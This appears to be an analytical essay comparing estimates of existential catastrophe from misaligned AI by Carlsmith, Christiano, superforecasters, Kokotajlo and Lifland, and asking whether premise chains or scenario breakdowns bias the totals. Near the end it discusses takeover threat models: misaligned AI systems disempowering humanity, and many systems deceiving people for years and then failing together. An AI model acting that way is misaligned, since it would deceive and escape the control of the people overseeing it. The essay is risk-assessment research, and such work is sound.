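An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because many of the experts had already considered the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems reasonable, but another reader pointed out that even if the format changed experts' answers by a factor of only a hundred, far less than it changed the public's, their 3% would become 0.03%. The institute's next steps included finding and validating better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts. In response,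 a reader suggested checking how the tournament's results change without the participants who handle small probabilities badly.

Small differences in wording have distorted judgments of much more familiar risks. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged how deadly various illnesses and accidents are. Some people were told how many Americans had died of heart attacks and estimated how many had survived one. Their answers implied about 27,500 deaths per 100,000 heart attacks. Others estimated how many people survive a heart attack for each one who dies, and their answers implied 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250. The two questions were almost the same, but the death rate implied by answers to the first was about 200 times as high.

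In a scenario breakdown, the answer format and the length of the list can reinforce each other and push the total up. Suppose a forecaster considers ten separate routes to extinction, finds each extremely unlikely, and writes 1% for each because it feels like the lowest reasonable answer. The total is 10%. If the same forecaster writes "1 in a million" for each route, the total is 1 in 100,000.

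## Do the two methods give different totals in practice?

In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about 5%. Two years later, Christiano listed ways the future could go wrong and got 46%. The method may have had little to do with the gap, since the two estimates cover different events and come from different people. The gap is still consistent with the view that long chains of premises lower the total and long lists of scenarios raise it.

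### Putting the estimates on the same footing

The last column of this table gives each row's nearest available figure for the probability that misaligned AI takes over or causes an existential catastrophe, assuming that AI capable of it is feasible.

| Estimate | Method | Event and causes | Deadline | Condition | Total | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Premise chain | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 5.1% | 7.9% |
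| Carlsmith, 2022 | Only the total published | Same | 2070 | None | Over 10% | Over 10% to 15% |
| Bates's survey, 2022 | Premise chain | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI, without deliberate misuse | None | Someone invents advanced AI | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Direct judgment | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | No other catastrophe comes first | 25% | About 31% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Scenario breakdown | Irreversibly damaged future, from any cause | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | 46% | 22% |
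| Seven superforecasters, 2024 | Scenario breakdown | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.94% | No adjustment possible |
| Lifland's risks by plan, 2026, with illustrative weights | Scenario breakdown | Misaligned AI takeover | None | Superintelligence around 2030 unless someone slows it down | 55% to 65% | 55% to 65% |

Without the timelines premise, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes 7.9%. He published no premises for his 2022 figure of "more than 10%", which becomes more than 15% if he still gave the timelines premise 65%, but doesn't change if he had come to regard it as certain. I have no exact equivalent of that premise for Samotsvety, so the table divides the group's 25% by its 81% for transformative AI by 2100, although transformative AI and Carlsmith's APS systems aren't the same thing. Christiano's 46% falls to 22% when only AI takeover is counted.

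These adjustments shrink the gap between Carlsmith and Christiano from ninefold to less than threefold. Christiano's estimate also starts from the point when someone has built powerful AI, whereas the 7.9% assumes only that building it is feasible. Dropping the incentives premise as well gives 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%, a little under half of Christiano's 22%. Christiano's figure is at most slightly more than twice Carlsmith's 2022 figure.

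The deadlines still differ. If the technology became feasible in 2065, Carlsmith's total would cover five years of danger and Christiano's would cover ten. Even if the deadlines matched, a twofold gap would mean little because both men consider the numbers so unstable.

The other estimates also give little reason to think that the choice of method explains the different totals. The lowest total in the table comes from a scenario breakdown, because the superforecasters who made it thought the risk was low. The chain in Bates's survey gives nearly the same figure as Christiano's list, and Soares got 77% from a chain of three premises. Carlsmith and Christiano each chose the method that suited their purpose, and neither published an independent estimate using the other method. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person's views, we need estimates from people who have used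 both methods.

### Do people's products match their totals?

Carlsmith's reviewers nearly provide such a test, because most of them gave a probability for each premise and then an overall figure. Open Philanthropy wanted only "a loose sense" of their views, according to the instructions reproduced in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021). *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains twelve people's answers, nine of which give a number for all six premises. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

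| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
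| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

Eight of the nine totals are within a percentage point of the product of the premise probabilities. The reviewers probably multiplied to get their totals, which makes the agreement less impressive than if they had judged the totals separately. Lifland wrote out the multiplication in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The questionnaire also encouraged multiplying by asking for the probability of catastrophe "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true", which is what the product measures.

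Lifland added that he would predict 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, whether or not it followed the six steps. That is 5 to 10 points above his original total, an increase of a sixth to a third. Carlsmith allowed a similar proportion for power-seeking catastrophes that skip a step, one or two points on top of 5%. The larger figures cover more kinds of catastrophe, so neither adjustment shows that multiplying gave the wrong answer.

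Kokotajlo's 65% is harder to explain. If he was answering the question as written, his premises contradict his total. His probabilities for timelines and alignment difficulty alone multiply to 58%, so the total would be too high even if he had given the other four premises 100%. If he was including other routes to catastrophe, they would have to add about 21 percentage points. Those points could hardly come from the 23% of futures in which APS systems aren't feasible by 2070. So catastrophe would have to occur anyway in nearly two thirds of the 33% of futures in which the systems are feasible but a later premise fails.

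It seems more likely that Kokotajlo didn't trust the product. His objections included the multiple-stage fallacy and an argument for giving at least some weight to pessimists' views. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls his 77% a bit too low, partly because he had made the estimates quickly without fully correcting for the same fallacy. But Kokotajlo and Soares were the two most pessimistic reviewers, so their upward corrections don't show that the others should have made one.

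The nine stated totals range from 0.00002% to 65%, a factor of more than three million, even though everyone used the same six premises. The choice of method would have to change the total by a similar factor to matter as much as who makes the estimate.

### Two reviewers who later divided the future by plan

Kokotajlo and Lifland both later estimated risks for the plans in AI 2040, so we can compare each forecaster's chain of premises with their breakdown by scenario. For a fair comparison, the chain should omit the timelines premise, since AI 2040 assumes that superintelligence is coming, and the catastrophe premise, since the newer estimates mostly concern takeover. Multiplying the remaining premises gives 58% for Kokotajlo and 49% for Lifland.

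Kokotajlo's 2026 figures imply a total risk of at least 43% to 48%, which is compatible with his old product, his old stated total and most higher numbers. His estimates for separate plans give a more useful rough estimate of 58.5% to 70.5%. The race has a 30% chance and adds 27 points. Plan A adds 1.5 points if it has a 10% chance and carries the 15% risk he gave 80,000 Hours. The remaining 60% of futures add 30 to 42 points if their average risk is between 50% and 70%, the upper figure being roughly his estimate for Plan C.

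| Forecaster | Chain, if the AI is feasible | Rough breakdown by plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 49% | 44% to 69% |
| Kokotajlo | 58% | 59% to 71% |

Lifland's range uses his own 25% chance of a race and illustrative weights for the other plans. For both men, the midpoint of the range from the breakdown is about 7 percentage points higher than the estimate from the chain. The two alleged biases would produce a gap in this direction, but there are simpler explanations. The chains allow for AI that arrives as late as 2070, after decades of safety research, while AI 2040 begins with superintelligence only a few years away. The forecasters have also had years to change their minds.

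Uncertainty about the weights has a limited effect on Kokotajlo's total. He recorded the interview in late July 2026, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), and Lawfare reports that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A. Moving 10 percentage points of probability between Plan A and the other plans would change his total by only about 4 to 6 points.

### Three answers from one panel

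Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasts by superforecasters, carried out the largest test of Carlsmith's chain. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith at the time, recommended a $231,000 contract for the work. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered the questions in isolation. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge one another and others could add forecasts. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023.

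| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of the 21, working alone | Median of the larger team, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall answer** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

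The team also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The same team's estimates therefore yield three figures for the danger from uncontrolled AI, 0.2%, 1% and 2.4%, and the highest is about twelve times the lowest.

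The product of a group's median estimates for each step can differ from the median of its members' totals, even if every member multiplies correctly. The difference between 0.2% and 1% therefore doesn't necessarily show that multiplying lowers estimates.

| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cleo | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| **Median** | **90%** | **90%** | **9%** |

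The product of the medians for the steps is 81%, while the median total is 9%. If Cleo changes both of her answers to 10%, the product falls to 1%, but the median total is still 9%. The product of the medians can therefore be far too high or far too low.

In the final round of Good Judgment's forecasts, the product of the median estimates for each step was below the median overall answer. When the 21 forecasters worked alone, the product was about three times the median overall answer, partly because they doubted different steps. One AI expert gave 100% to both incentives and alignment difficulty but 0.001% to high-impact failures. One non-expert gave 5% to timelines, then 40% to disempowerment and 95% to catastrophe. Both forecasters' totals were very low, but taking the median for each step largely hides their individual doubts.

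The 2.4% is also a product of medians, and it concerns a different event. It covers catastrophes up to 2200 rather than 2070. The extra 130 years could matter a great deal, because the skeptics in FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of Rosenberg and colleagues' project, expected many of the dangers to come later. The estimate also includes loss of control that doesn't follow Carlsmith's six steps.

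The estimates also concern different technologies. The 40% is the chance that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, while the 80% for timelines is the chance that APS systems are possible and affordable to build. Carlsmith accepts that the two numbers are technically compatible but questions whether the definitions justify such a large gap. The 2.4% also leaves out general intelligence that arrives after 2070. The team gave a 60% chance of general intelligence by 2100, so the total would be 3.6% if the risk were still 6% for systems that arrived after 2070.

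### Did multiplying change the superforecasters' answers?

Good Judgment added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, asking the superforecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Their estimates allow a partial answer, since 20 of the original 21 estimated all six premises and everyone gave some kind of overall figure.

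Allowing for rounding, 13 of the 20 overall figures match the product. Three others are hard to compare because one person wrote "less than 1%", another wrote "20% or around 0%", and a third made two sets of forecasts under different definitions, which the spreadsheet averages. The remaining four figures clearly differ from the product.

| Superforecaster | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
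| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The two AI experts gave higher totals than their premises imply. Expert 4's premises imply a 2.4% chance of even a trillion-dollar failure, but the expert gave existential catastrophe a 5% chance. Expert 9's premises imply a 4% chance that humanity loses power, but the expert's stated total was 15%. Unless they were being inconsistent, the experts were estimating a different event from the one their premises describe. They may have included other routes to catastrophe, or they may have found the product of their probabilities unbelievable and replaced it.

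Among the 17 people with comparable figures, the median is 0.2% for the products and 0.3% for the stated totals. The means are 1.7% and 2.8%, and the difference between them comes almost entirely from the two AI experts. The stated totals were also higher than the products in Bates's survey.

Adding Carlsmith's nine reviewers makes 26 people. Of these, 21 gave a total that roughly matches the product of their premise probabilities, four gave a higher total, and one gave a lower one. If multiplying does lower estimates, few of these people corrected for it. But the 21 matches don't show that the products were unbiased, since most of those people may never have formed a separate overall judgment.

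### Where the totals come from

People with the same total can have almost opposite views of the premises. Wallace, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, and the anonymous software engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace gave the premise on timelines 10% and the one on high-impact failures 95%, while the engineer gave them 90% and 10%. If APS systems turned out to be feasible, the engineer's product would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%, while Wallace's chance of human disempowerment would rise from 1.7% to 17%, nearly seven times the engineer's figure.

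Aschenbrenner's total was a tenth of Carlsmith's, although he kept Carlsmith's probabilities for three of the premises. He lowered the probability for timelines from 65% to 25%, for disempowerment from 40% to 20% and for catastrophe from 95% to 50%, which divides the total by 2.6, 2 and 1.9 respectively. He named disempowerment and catastrophe as his main disagreements, but his change to timelines lowers the total more than either. The numbers reflect his views in about July 2021.

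Alignment difficulty is the most common source of disagreement between Carlsmith and the nine reviewers in the table. Four of them changed his probability for this premise by a larger proportion than for any other. Garfinkel, who lowered it to 15%, thought that developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Levinstein and Nanda raised it to 65% and 70%.

The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mainly about what would happen in a world with dangerous AI that is hard to align. They were more inclined than he was to expect such a world, since their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But for the last three premises, his numbers multiply to 25% and theirs to 0.5%. Of the original 21 superforecasters, 13 gave disempowerment the lowest probability of any premise or tied it for lowest.

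The last premise is that losing power permanently to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks this is largely a question of ethics, so he is less willing to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the team's 40% with his 95% would raise their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about whether people could stop AI systems that had already done enormous damage.

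Aschenbrenner offers one reason to think the totals could differ. In his view, people, companies and countries have always had conflicting aims, and competition keeps them in check. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet it hasn't taken over. A rogue AI would face governments with many other AI systems on their side, and those governments could cut off its computing power by intercepting chip shipments or bombing data centers. He thinks it could win only if its abilities grew very suddenly, or if many systems deceived people for years and then failed in the same way.

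Carlsmith replied that AI systems could keep competing with one another while people lost control of them all, just as chimpanzees have very little power in a world that no single human rules. The systems wouldn't need to conspire, because if nobody knew how to align them, they would all be misaligned for the same reason. He thought an advantage such as control over computing power would help only temporarily at best, unless people also learned to build aligned systems that could compete. He thought this was probably the main source of their disagreement.

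Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who co-wrote AI 2040, have a similar dispute. They differ much more over how a race would end than over how likely one is. The race also accounts for the largest share of the total calculated from Lifland's risks. In Christiano's list, the largest group of bad outcomes is the mixture of failures that he had thought about only in passing.

Unlike Carlsmith's chain, the breakdown by plan can show how much an estimate depends on whether governments cooperate. His 40% for disempowerment averages over worlds in which governments cooperate and worlds in which they race, and so does the superforecasters' 5%. The superforecasters might expect governments to cooperate after a serious failure, or they might expect people to regain control even during a race. Either belief could produce the 5%, but only someone who holds the first would need to raise it much if cooperation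 began to look unlikely.
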